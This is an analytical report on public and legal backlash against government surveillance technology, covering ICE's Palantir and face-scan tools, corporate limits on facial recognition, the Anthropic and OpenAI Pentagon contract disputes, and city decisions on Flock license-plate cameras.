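Thirteen former Palantir employees published an open letter in May 2025 condemning the company's work for the Trump administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in December some current employees were discussing whether Palantir should drop the ICE contract if the agency acted outside the law or violated the company's civil liberties principles. The newspaper couldn't establish whether senior executives were involved. Palantir signed the $1 billion agreement ten weeks later.

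In November 2025 a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked DHS to stop using the Mobile Fortify app immediately. According to EPIC (2025), people could not refuse a scan, and the agency would keep their data for 15 years even if they were citizens. In its letter, the coalition also noted that ICE had not completed a privacy impact assessment, a public study of a system's risks, although the department's preliminary review had found that the app needed one.

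A missing privacy assessment is embarrassing for an agency, but outsiders have trouble forcing it to write one. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that EPIC could not sue over missing assessments for a planned census question because it had not shown that its members suffered the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. DHS has continued to go without required assessments. In September, Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE never published one for ELITE, a Palantir app that helps officers find people to deport, and gave new hires access before they had passed background checks.

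Senate Democrats introduced a bill in early 2026 to bar ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using face recognition, Biometric Update reported. Republicans controlled both houses, so the bill's sponsors could not force a hearing or a vote. Bills on purchased data had not become law either.

Illinois and Chicago sued on January 12, 2026, mainly over Operation Midway Blitz, the immigration campaign around Chicago, but a section of the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also challenged the face and fingerprint scans. Congress had authorized biometric checks to record noncitizens entering and leaving the country. At the border, the government had limited how long it kept the data and let citizens opt out. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* summarized the plaintiffs'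 argument that the agencies abandoned these limits when they began using the tools on city streets.

DHS asked the court to dismiss the case in March, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Judge Sara Ellis dismissed it around December 1. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reported that she found the plaintiffs had sued too late and had not shown standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that a court could remedy. She gave them until February 1, 2027, to file again. Ellis also wrote that she did not condone the administration's actions, according to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026). Because she dismissed the suit over timing and standing, the scans continue without a ruling on whether they are legal.

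People who observed ICE operations in Maine have also sued. Records from their case show how information ICE stores about a person can reach the system that screens travelers at the border, according to Kimery (2026) in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. Suits like this one may get further than suits brought by states, because a person whom an agent has scanned or recorded can more easily describe a personal injury.

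### Why the agencies responded differently

Under the IRS plan, taxpayers in every congressional district would have seen a demand for a face scan before they could view their tax records online. Senators could oppose the plan without siding with an unpopular group. ICE aims its tools mainly at people who can't vote, although Mobile Fortify also scans citizens, and people whose addresses turn up in a Palantir search never see the query.

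Visibility doesn't fully explain which programs survive, though. TIA was still research, so nobody had encountered it in daily life, and its opponents relied on its name, seal and director to make their case. Mobile Fortify is still in use, even though agents using it hold a phone up to people's faces in public.

In 2003 a Republican Congress defunded TIA under a Republican president, so one-party government doesn't always protect a surveillance program. But TIA was an obscure project that few Republicans felt obliged to defend, whereas mass deportation was one of President Trump's central promises. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion outside the annual budget, which the agency can spend through September 2029. Removing a program's funding from a yearly spending bill, as Congress did with TIA, would now affect only part of ICE's money.

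An agency's mission probably best explains whether its program was dropped, moved or kept. The IRS could collect taxes without selfies. DARPA develops technology for other agencies to use, so closing its program left behind software that intelligence officials still wanted. ICE's main job includes finding and deporting people, and Palantir's systems hold the files it works from. Cancelling those systems would disrupt open cases across the country, and each additional system that moves to Palantir, such as the one for visa tracking, makes it harder for ICE to leave the company.

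These cases can't show how much each factor mattered, because the IRS plan was the easiest target on nearly all of them. A dispute from the summer of 2026 is a closer comparison because it involved DHS under the same president. The federal government demanded data on commercial driver's licenses, and DHS subpoenaed an association of state motor vehicle agencies. A group of states sued on August 13. A federal court in Virginia paused the demand that day and on September 17 granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Demand for Commercial Driver License Data* (2026). The government still needed records that the states had collected, so the states could go to court before it got them, whereas in the Chicago case Illinois and the city were trying to stop federal agents from using tools the government already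 had.

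## Companies that limit their own surveillance sales

Some companies that make surveillance software have refused to sell it to the government or have attached conditions. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their facial recognition business in June 2020. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using them. Only some of these limits lasted, and police and the military could usually buy similar technology from another company.

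### Three pledges in four days

On June 8, 2020, two weeks after George Floyd's murder, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter about police reform that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon announced its own limit on June 10 and Microsoft on June 11.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What it left open | What happened later |
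|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software to anyone | Systems built for one customer | In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics platform that includes face matching for police |
| Amazon | To bar police from its face-matching service, Rekognition, for one year | Use by groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children | In May 2021 it extended the ban with no end date |
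| Microsoft | Not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governs it | Federal agencies and foreign police | In 2024 it also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

Critics had been pressing these companies for two years. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and a Chinese company that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The same year the ACLU ran pictures of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the software to accept weak matches. In 2019 a shareholder proposal that Amazon stop selling Rekognition to governments received fewer than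 3% of votes. Nothing about the software changed in the spring of 2020, so the protests very likely explain the timing of the companies' limits.

The companies gave up few sales by making these pledges. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police at the time. Amazon had one well-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which lost a tool it had used since 2017. Orlando, Florida, had already abandoned a trial. Most other departments were unaffected because their software came from less famous suppliers such as NEC, Idemia, Cognitec and Rank One Computing. The match that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams came from a product sold by DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from NEC and Rank One. Clearview AI also continued to sell its facial recognition software.

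The pledges were also narrower than the headlines suggested. Under Amazon's terms, the ban covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations. In early 2024, the Justice Department released an inventory listing an FBI project that was starting to use Rekognition to sort images and video, which Amazon's terms do not clearly forbid. Amazon also still sells face recognition to homeowners through Ring.

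None of the three companies appears to have returned to the American police market by December 2026, and Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for. The pledges have therefore outlasted several city bans from the same period. But they did little to limit what police can do, because sales mostly moved to other vendors, and often the companies had no police sales to give up.

### How Axon and Google changed their policies

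In June 2019 the outside ethics board of Axon, which now handles Ring's police requests, advised against putting face matching on body cameras because it found the technology was not yet reliable enough to justify it. Axon agreed not to sell it. Three years later nine board members resigned because the company had announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers, which most of the board had opposed.

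In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. About 50 officers were to wear the cameras without receiving alerts, and specialists would check the matches afterward. Axon called the trial research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the company's ethics board, said police shouldn't use a technology with such risks without clear evidence of its benefits. The software had improved since 2019, so Axon could reasonably reconsider the question. But after the resignations, the board could no longer advise the company in public.

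In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published a list of things it would not build, including surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms." This wording left Google to judge which surveillance was acceptable. Palantir later took over much of the Maven work.

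On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but names no use that it will refuse. Explaining the change, two senior executives said that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had similarly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms the year before.

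A company can drop its own rule much more easily than a government can repeal a law. Google dropped its own rule on surveillance by editing a web page, while Virginia's legislators had to debate their facial recognition ban in public and vote on it before police could use the software again.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that can answer questions, analyze documents and carry out tasks. American defense and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes for military use.

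The department's version of Claude had looser rules than the public one. It could analyze foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had always prohibited its use for "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include such a clause.

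At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but set a deadline of 5 p.m. that Friday. If the company refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk," a category Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to force it to supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and a necessity for it.

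Anthropic's chief executive refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law was out of date. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and until recently nobody had the staff to read them all. AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale." The exceptions didn't cover foreign intelligence, which Anthropic said it supported.

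### The retaliation and the court rulings

On Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA began ending their use of its products. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders blocked all staff from using Anthropic's tools.

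The government was less consistent in private. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal letter, the under secretary who had called it a hostile company emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's announcement also let the military keep using Claude for months. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude to identify targets in Iran after the ban.

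Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. Anthropic could not alter or shut down the department's copy of Claude, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

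The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has sided with the government on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case. In its order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court acknowledged that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses, but the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion as holding that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

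The rulings concern different laws, so the September decision doesn't undo Lin's. Anthropic has defeated the president's order and one designation but is still subject to the other. On October 13, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had overturned rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

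CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors unsure what might trigger it. None of the companies that limited facial recognition in 2020 had faced a penalty for doing so. If the ruling stands, a company that tries to limit how the government uses its product risks losing far more than the sale.

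### How OpenAI's wording changed in three days

OpenAI signed its own agreement for the military's classified networks on February 27, the day of the deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, ruled out three uses as "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Tech Policy Press website found this perplexing, since the first two looked like the terms over which Anthropic had just lost its contracts.

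The contract was much weaker than the list. It allowed the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," then barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities." On a literal reading, the department could still monitor Americans as long as some rule constrained it. One of the listed authorities, Executive Order 12333, lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, which can include Americans' messages. Techdirt founder Mike Masnick concluded that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance," according to Fortune (2026).

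The term "private information" was another weakness. Data brokers sell phone location histories to anyone who pays, so the department could argue that these records were not private. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, noted that the clause did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers.

On March 2 OpenAI announced additional wording. The table sets the versions beside Anthropic's limit.

| | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI's addition, March 2 |
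|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | "Mass surveillance of Americans" | "Unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Intentional domestic surveillance, including "deliberate tracking" |
| Whom it protects | Americans | "U.S. persons" | "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Purchased data | Amodei's main example of what he wanted to prevent | Arguably not covered | Covered by name |
| Uses that are already legal | Forbidden if they amount to mass surveillance | Allowed | Disputed, because the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws" |

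The mention of purchased data is the most important change. Buying it is legal, so if the new sentence means what it appears to mean, the department has accepted a restriction that no court or statute imposes. The addition goes further than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it covers deliberate tracking of a single person, whereas Anthropic objected only to mass surveillance.

The qualifying words could undo much of the ban. Suppose the department buys phone location records for a city to find foreign agents, and the records include half a million residents. A model that analyzes all the records would examine the movements of half a million people, but the department could say that it deliberately tracked only the agents. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card." The opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable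 laws," is equally unclear. It could mean that the ban adds to the law, or that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the clause would not protect foreign students, workers on temporary visas or people without legal status. OpenAI's agreement with the military also does not bind other departments, including Homeland Security, which oversees ICE.

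OpenAI added that the military's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, didn't believe this, because the exclusion would keep the tools from analysts working on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that receives some of its money from Anthropic. But by OpenAI's own account, a new agreement could end the exclusion.

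Laws and policies can also change. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance rules "as they exist today," so loosening those rules later would not loosen the contract. The published text supports this for weapons, citing a directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives and to laws that Congress has amended many times. One expert told Fortune that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the department from changing its policies.

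### Who could tell if the department broke the terms

Anthropic's limit was only a promise by its customer. The company could not enforce the limit through the software, read the department's prompts or see directly how the department used Claude. If analysts had used Claude to profile Americans on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

OpenAI says its arrangement solves this problem. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own safety software, including classifiers that label requests by type and can flag forbidden ones. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI argues that these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and says it could end the contract if the department did.

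That is more than Anthropic had, and it could catch an openly worded request. It would work less well on uses that the clause doesn't clearly allow or prohibit. A classifier can detect a request to summarize where 500 phones were last month, but it can't easily determine whether the phones' owners are Americans, whether the department bought the records, or what the analyst intends. An engineer who does find a violation may also be unable to tell the public, because the work is classified.

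Outsiders can't check how much of this is in the contract. The Intercept sued for the contract papers and in September 2026 published what it had received. The government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI document dated February 27. That document predates the March additions, so the public knows the revised wording only from what OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have released.

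Another document in the set described versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work, meaning they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a government lawyer first confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. By that account, the department still asked for a model that would seldom refuse. Both sides now agree that the phrase is not in the final agreement, but neither has released a copy.

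### What users and employees changed

Customers reacted within a day. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28 compared with the day before. That weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's U.S. App Store. On March 6 protesters set up models of killer robots in front of the Capitol.

The 295% jump in deletions was probably smaller than it sounds. If one user in a thousand normally deletes an app on a given day, the jump would bring that to about four in a thousand. The figure also leaves out people who use ChatGPT in a browser and does not account for people who later reinstalled the app. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many subscribers it lost, and no public measurement shows whether the losses lasted.

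Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google also signed a protest, according to the conservative website Townhall. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned in early March, saying that the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that act without human approval. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

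This pressure changed the contract's wording. Altman admitted that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy," in a message that Axios published along with the new clauses. OpenAI announced the additions two days after calling its agreement stronger than any earlier one, and nothing else of note changed in between. The evidence that pressure caused the change is therefore about as good as it was for the IRS and its face scans. But OpenAI kept the contract. On the scale set out at the start, its critics won a changed setting, and outsiders can't see whether that change is still in effect.

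Google employees achieved less. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, tried to stop Google from signing a similar deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that senior managers insisted the company would not give in, and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Google then quietly signed the deal. On May 1 the Defense Department named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass." More researchers had left by October.

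Google's employees had stopped Project Maven in 2018 with much the same methods. Maven was a single contract that few outsiders had heard of, and Google had no military AI business to protect. By 2026 its competitors were signing military AI contracts, it had dropped its own written limits, and the government had just punished a company that refused. These differences probably matter more than any decline in the employees' commitment.

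Little is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, so theirs presumably include it. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received from either company, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, where such a section would most likely appear. Neither company answered its questions.

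Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of much, because at least three competitors took on the classified work and a ninth or tenth supplier would not be hard to find. Its larger effect was to make "all lawful uses" a subject of public argument. Without the refusal, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish a surveillance clause, let alone rewrite one.

### Who should decide what is allowed

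The government argues that voters choose the president and Congress but did not elect Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. After Lin's August ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a practical version of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a commander who relies on a tool can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

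Testimony by the under secretary, Emil Michael, gives this argument some support. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated during the negotiations that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, an official would have had to phone a company executive in an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, but offering to grant exceptions would still let the company decide which ones to grant.

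Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. It claimed only that a seller may decline to take part in something that is legal only because lawmakers have not dealt with it yet. For example, Congress never voted to let agencies use AI to assemble profiles of Americans from records bought from data brokers. It passed its privacy laws before anyone could do so. An administration that relies on this gap can say that its actions are lawful, but not that voters or their representatives approved them.

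Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting a clause that forbade it would have meant giving up only the principle that suppliers don't set terms. The Pentagon and Anthropic may also have meant different things by "mass surveillance." *All Lawful Use*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that officials tend to reserve "mass domestic surveillance" for searching everyone's records at once, and call building the database "gathering." On that usage, the government can hold records on nearly everyone and truthfully deny conducting mass surveillance. Anthropic was objecting to what AI makes possible once the government has those records.

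The suppliers' own record is the weakest part of their case. Google, Axon and OpenAI have loosened limits they once presented as principles, and Anthropic's executives could do the same without anyone else's approval. A statute would bind every supplier and agency, and would address the objection that companies are making public policy. Under OpenAI's agreement, the department planned a more modest measure, a working group on privacy and national security whose announced members are AI companies, cloud providers and the department's own officials.

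## Which conditions separate the reversals from the failures

Similar protests at Google had opposite results in 2018 and 2026, so the target's circumstances probably matter at least as much as the protesters' methods.

A surveillance deal might be easier to stop when people can see the technology, someone has documented abuse of it, and opponents come from both parties. It might also be easier to stop when one identifiable decision-maker has the power to end it, soon faces a vote, a renewal date or lost sales, and would lose little it relies on by stopping, regardless of the contract's price. A reversal might be more likely to last if no other supplier or agency is ready to provide the same capability and the limit is in a law that someone can enforce.

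The table shows whether each condition held in sixteen cases at the time of the decision. "Partly" means a condition held weakly or for only some of the people involved. A dash means the deal continued, so the question of a lasting end does not apply.

| Case | Visible | Abuse documented | One decider | Vote, renewal or sales at stake | Both parties opposed | Cheap to stop | Result | Substitute ready | Enforceable law |
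|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring's Flock link, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Cancelled | Yes | No |
| Ring's Axon link, 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | Kept | – | – |
| Flock in Tempe, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Cancelled | Partly | No |
| Flock in Dallas, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Kept | – | – |
| Flock in San Diego, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cancelled | Partly | Partly |
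| Clearview's private customers | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Dropped | Partly | Yes |
| Clearview's government customers | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Kept | – | – |
| Police face searches, Virginia, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned for a year | Yes | Partly |
| Police face searches, New Orleans, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Banned, then loosened | Yes | Partly |
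| Police face searches, Detroit, 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Kept | – | – |
| IRS face scans, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Requirement dropped | Partly | No |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defunded | Yes | Partly |
| Immigration agencies' tools, 2025–26 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Kept | – | – |
| Big companies' face recognition for police, 2020 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Sales limited | Yes | No |
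| Google's Project Maven, 2018 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Not renewed | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Wording changed | – | – |

Many of these entries are judgments that another reader could reasonably change, but the cost of stopping comes closest to separating the cases. That cost was low in nine of the ten cases in which a deal or program ended, at least for a time, and in none of the five in which it simply continued. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who fills in the column already knows how each case ended, and the cost can look low in hindsight when a company dropped a deal without visible harm. Comparing pairs of similar cases is a harder test.

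### Tempe and Dallas

Tempe switched off its Flock cameras on August 26, 2026. In a nonbinding vote a week later, all but three members of the Dallas City Council opposed cutting funding for their city's cameras, according to Cardona (2026) in *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras*. Visibility and reports of misuse don't explain the difference, because residents of both cities could see the cameras and both councils had heard about officers elsewhere who tracked former partners. Public opinion doesn't explain it either. At the time of the Dallas vote, a statewide poll found that 63.6% of likely Texas voters opposed plate readers, according to WBAP's *Dallas Council Signals It Will Keep Flock Cameras* (2026).

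The two police departments did use the cameras at very different rates. In mid-August Tempe had 33 cameras and had logged 746 search sessions in the previous 30 days, or about 23 per camera, the Phoenix television station ABC15 reported. Dallas police told their council that they ran 13,000 searches a week, Brown reported. That is about 56,000 in 30 days, or roughly 90 for each of the 621 cameras Dallas then had. The true gap may be smaller, since one session can contain several searches.

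Dallas had more money to save by cancelling than Tempe did, $1.5 million compared with a contract worth $80,000, according to Gioino. The loss to police and how voters might judge a council that took the cameras away mattered more in Dallas. Council member Cara Mendelsohn called the cameras the most important investigative tool she had seen and did not want the vote to become "Defund the Police 2.0."

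Dallas still lost about half its cameras because Governor Abbott paused the state money that paid for them. The day before the council's vote, police announced that they would turn off those 321 cameras by September 15. The council kept the 300 cameras already in the city's budget, but the city did not immediately pay for the others.

San Diego doesn't fit this explanation. It had 500 cameras, and its police credited them with helping in hundreds of investigations, yet its council shut them off in November. San Diego had a scandal in its own police department and an ordinance that brought the cameras up for a vote every year. In Dallas, council member Adam Bazaldua could argue only that abuse elsewhere might happen there. Perhaps abuse elsewhere is enough to end a program that police use lightly, while one they use heavily survives until the city has its own scandal, but three cities are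 too few to establish that.

### Who can decide, and when

Every deal in the table had someone who could have stopped it, so we can't use it to test whether a single decider matters. Austin, Texas, is a better test. Local organizers persuaded the city to end its Flock contract in June 2025, two years after the council had approved it over strong opposition, EFF reported. By February 2026 the Texas Department of Public Safety, a state agency, had put up its own Flock cameras along major roads in Austin, according to the campaign site Ban the Cams (*Austin rejected license plate readers. DPS has brought them back*, 2026). The vendor and the city were the same, but this time residents had no local official to lobby. The state kept the data for a year, compared with Austin's limit of seven days. Abbott's August order told state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras, though it isn't clear whether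 the ones in Austin came down.

Flagstaff's council had the same problem on a smaller scale. KNAU (2025) reported that Northern Arizona University, state agencies and some businesses kept using plate readers in and near the city after the council ended the city's program in December 2025.

An approaching election or renewal date predicts reversal less well than one might expect. Dallas kept its cameras even though it had a budget to pass, while Tempe shut its system down without a similar deadline. Tempe's contract ran through September 2027, according to Phoenix New Times (2025), and the council election had taken place in March. The election may still have mattered by changing who made the decision. The newspaper had expected Flock to be an issue in that campaign, and one of the candidates, Bobby Nichols, was on the council by August, defending the shutdown as a matter of legal principle.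 Similarly, the council in Bandera, Texas, voted 3–2 in May 2026 to cancel a system that a previous council had approved, according to Bandera Bulletin's *Council votes to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026).

Renewal dates matter most when a council is evenly split. In December 2025, the city council in San Marcos, Texas, split 3–3, with one abstention, on whether to extend its Flock contract for another year. The city had already sent Flock a notice of nonrenewal, The Austin Chronicle reported, so the tie ended the program. If the contract had renewed automatically, the tie would have kept the program going.

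A renewal date can also lead to a delay. In July 2026, Cleveland's council voted 9–6 to extend its Flock contract for only six months, with new privacy protections, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). "We cannot have the license plate readers go dark," said Michael Polensek, a council member. The Dallas council had the same concern, but opponents had twice as many votes in Cleveland.

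### Visible cameras and documented abuse

The visibility of Flock's cameras helps explain why people became angry at that company in particular. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told NPR that once people know what the cameras look like, they realize how many there are. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks systems that combine face recognition, gunshot detectors, drones and other tools in one police hub are far more worrying. Yet those systems have drawn almost no large protests, according to MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026), which carried NPR's report.

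However, a system's visibility doesn't reliably predict whether its deal will end. Few people saw Total Information Awareness, Clearview's private searches or the app that Norfolk's gang detectives were using, yet all three met with some kind of ban. In each case a newspaper made the public aware of the system, whereas Flock's opponents can see its cameras on poles.

Documented abuse appears to build opposition by changing which use of a technology people have in mind. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, summarizes a 2024 American survey by Boudreaux and colleagues. Almost 80% of respondents supported using license plate readers to follow a vehicle suspected of involvement in a crime, but fewer than 30% supported using them to identify the owners of vehicles at polling places. Someone who approves of the cameras because they help catch car thieves may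 come to oppose them after learning that an officer used them to follow a former girlfriend.

In Detroit, documented abuse and organized opposition did not end police use of face recognition. Police had been using it since 2017 under a contract with DataWorks Plus that the council never approved, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public participation in AI policy. By September 2020, the city had the country's first publicly known false arrest linked to the technology, and a coalition had organized against it for years. Tawana Petty, an activist, told the council that "predominately white cities" were banning it. The organizers won an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology, but police kept the software they already had, a result the paper calls "absorption without consequence."

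Austin banned police face recognition that same year without any known false arrest of its own. The most likely reason for the difference is that Detroit already had a contract for the technology and a network of cameras to use it with. If so, a local scandal can sometimes overcome the difficulty of ending an existing program, as it seems to have done in San Diego.

### Ring's two links

Ring's partnerships with Flock and Axon come close to a controlled comparison. Both were meant to send the same police requests to the same camera owners. Ring faced the same outcry over both in the same week, but it cancelled the Flock partnership and kept the Axon one. Techyes' *Ring flock partnership breakup does not fix problems* (2026) described the cancellation as an obvious attempt to regain goodwill.

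Ties to immigration enforcement can't explain Ring's choice between Flock and Axon. Axon holds several multimillion-dollar contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, for products that include body cameras and Tasers, according to MPR News. Flock had only pilot programs, and those were paused. The companies also differed in two other ways. Flock was the company people were angry at, and its link had never gone live, so dropping it took nothing away from any police department. Because both were true of Flock, we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. The case for public anger as the cause would be much stronger if Flock's link had been running for a year and Ring had still cut it.

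### The IRS and the immigration agencies

The two main federal disputes over face scans show that backlash can succeed before any abuse occurs. The IRS dropped its plan before anyone had misused it. Opponents of Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, had far more evidence and more than a year to use it, but they have not stopped the app.

Opponents of Mobile Fortify lacked Republican support. The Washington Times (2022) described "massive bipartisan pushback" from senior lawmakers against the IRS plan, even though most of them presumably shared its aim of keeping scammers out of taxpayers' records. Opposition from one party is easier to withstand, partly because it can rally the other. A boycott can similarly prompt a company's supporters to buy more. Anna Tuchman, a marketing professor at Northwestern University who has studied these "buycotts," says they are becoming more common, according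 to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*.

Stopping was also harder for ICE, which relied on its tool, than for the IRS, which did not. No federal case combines opposition from both parties with a tool the agency relied on, so the federal cases can't show which condition decided the result. Dallas and San Diego had both conditions but opposite outcomes.

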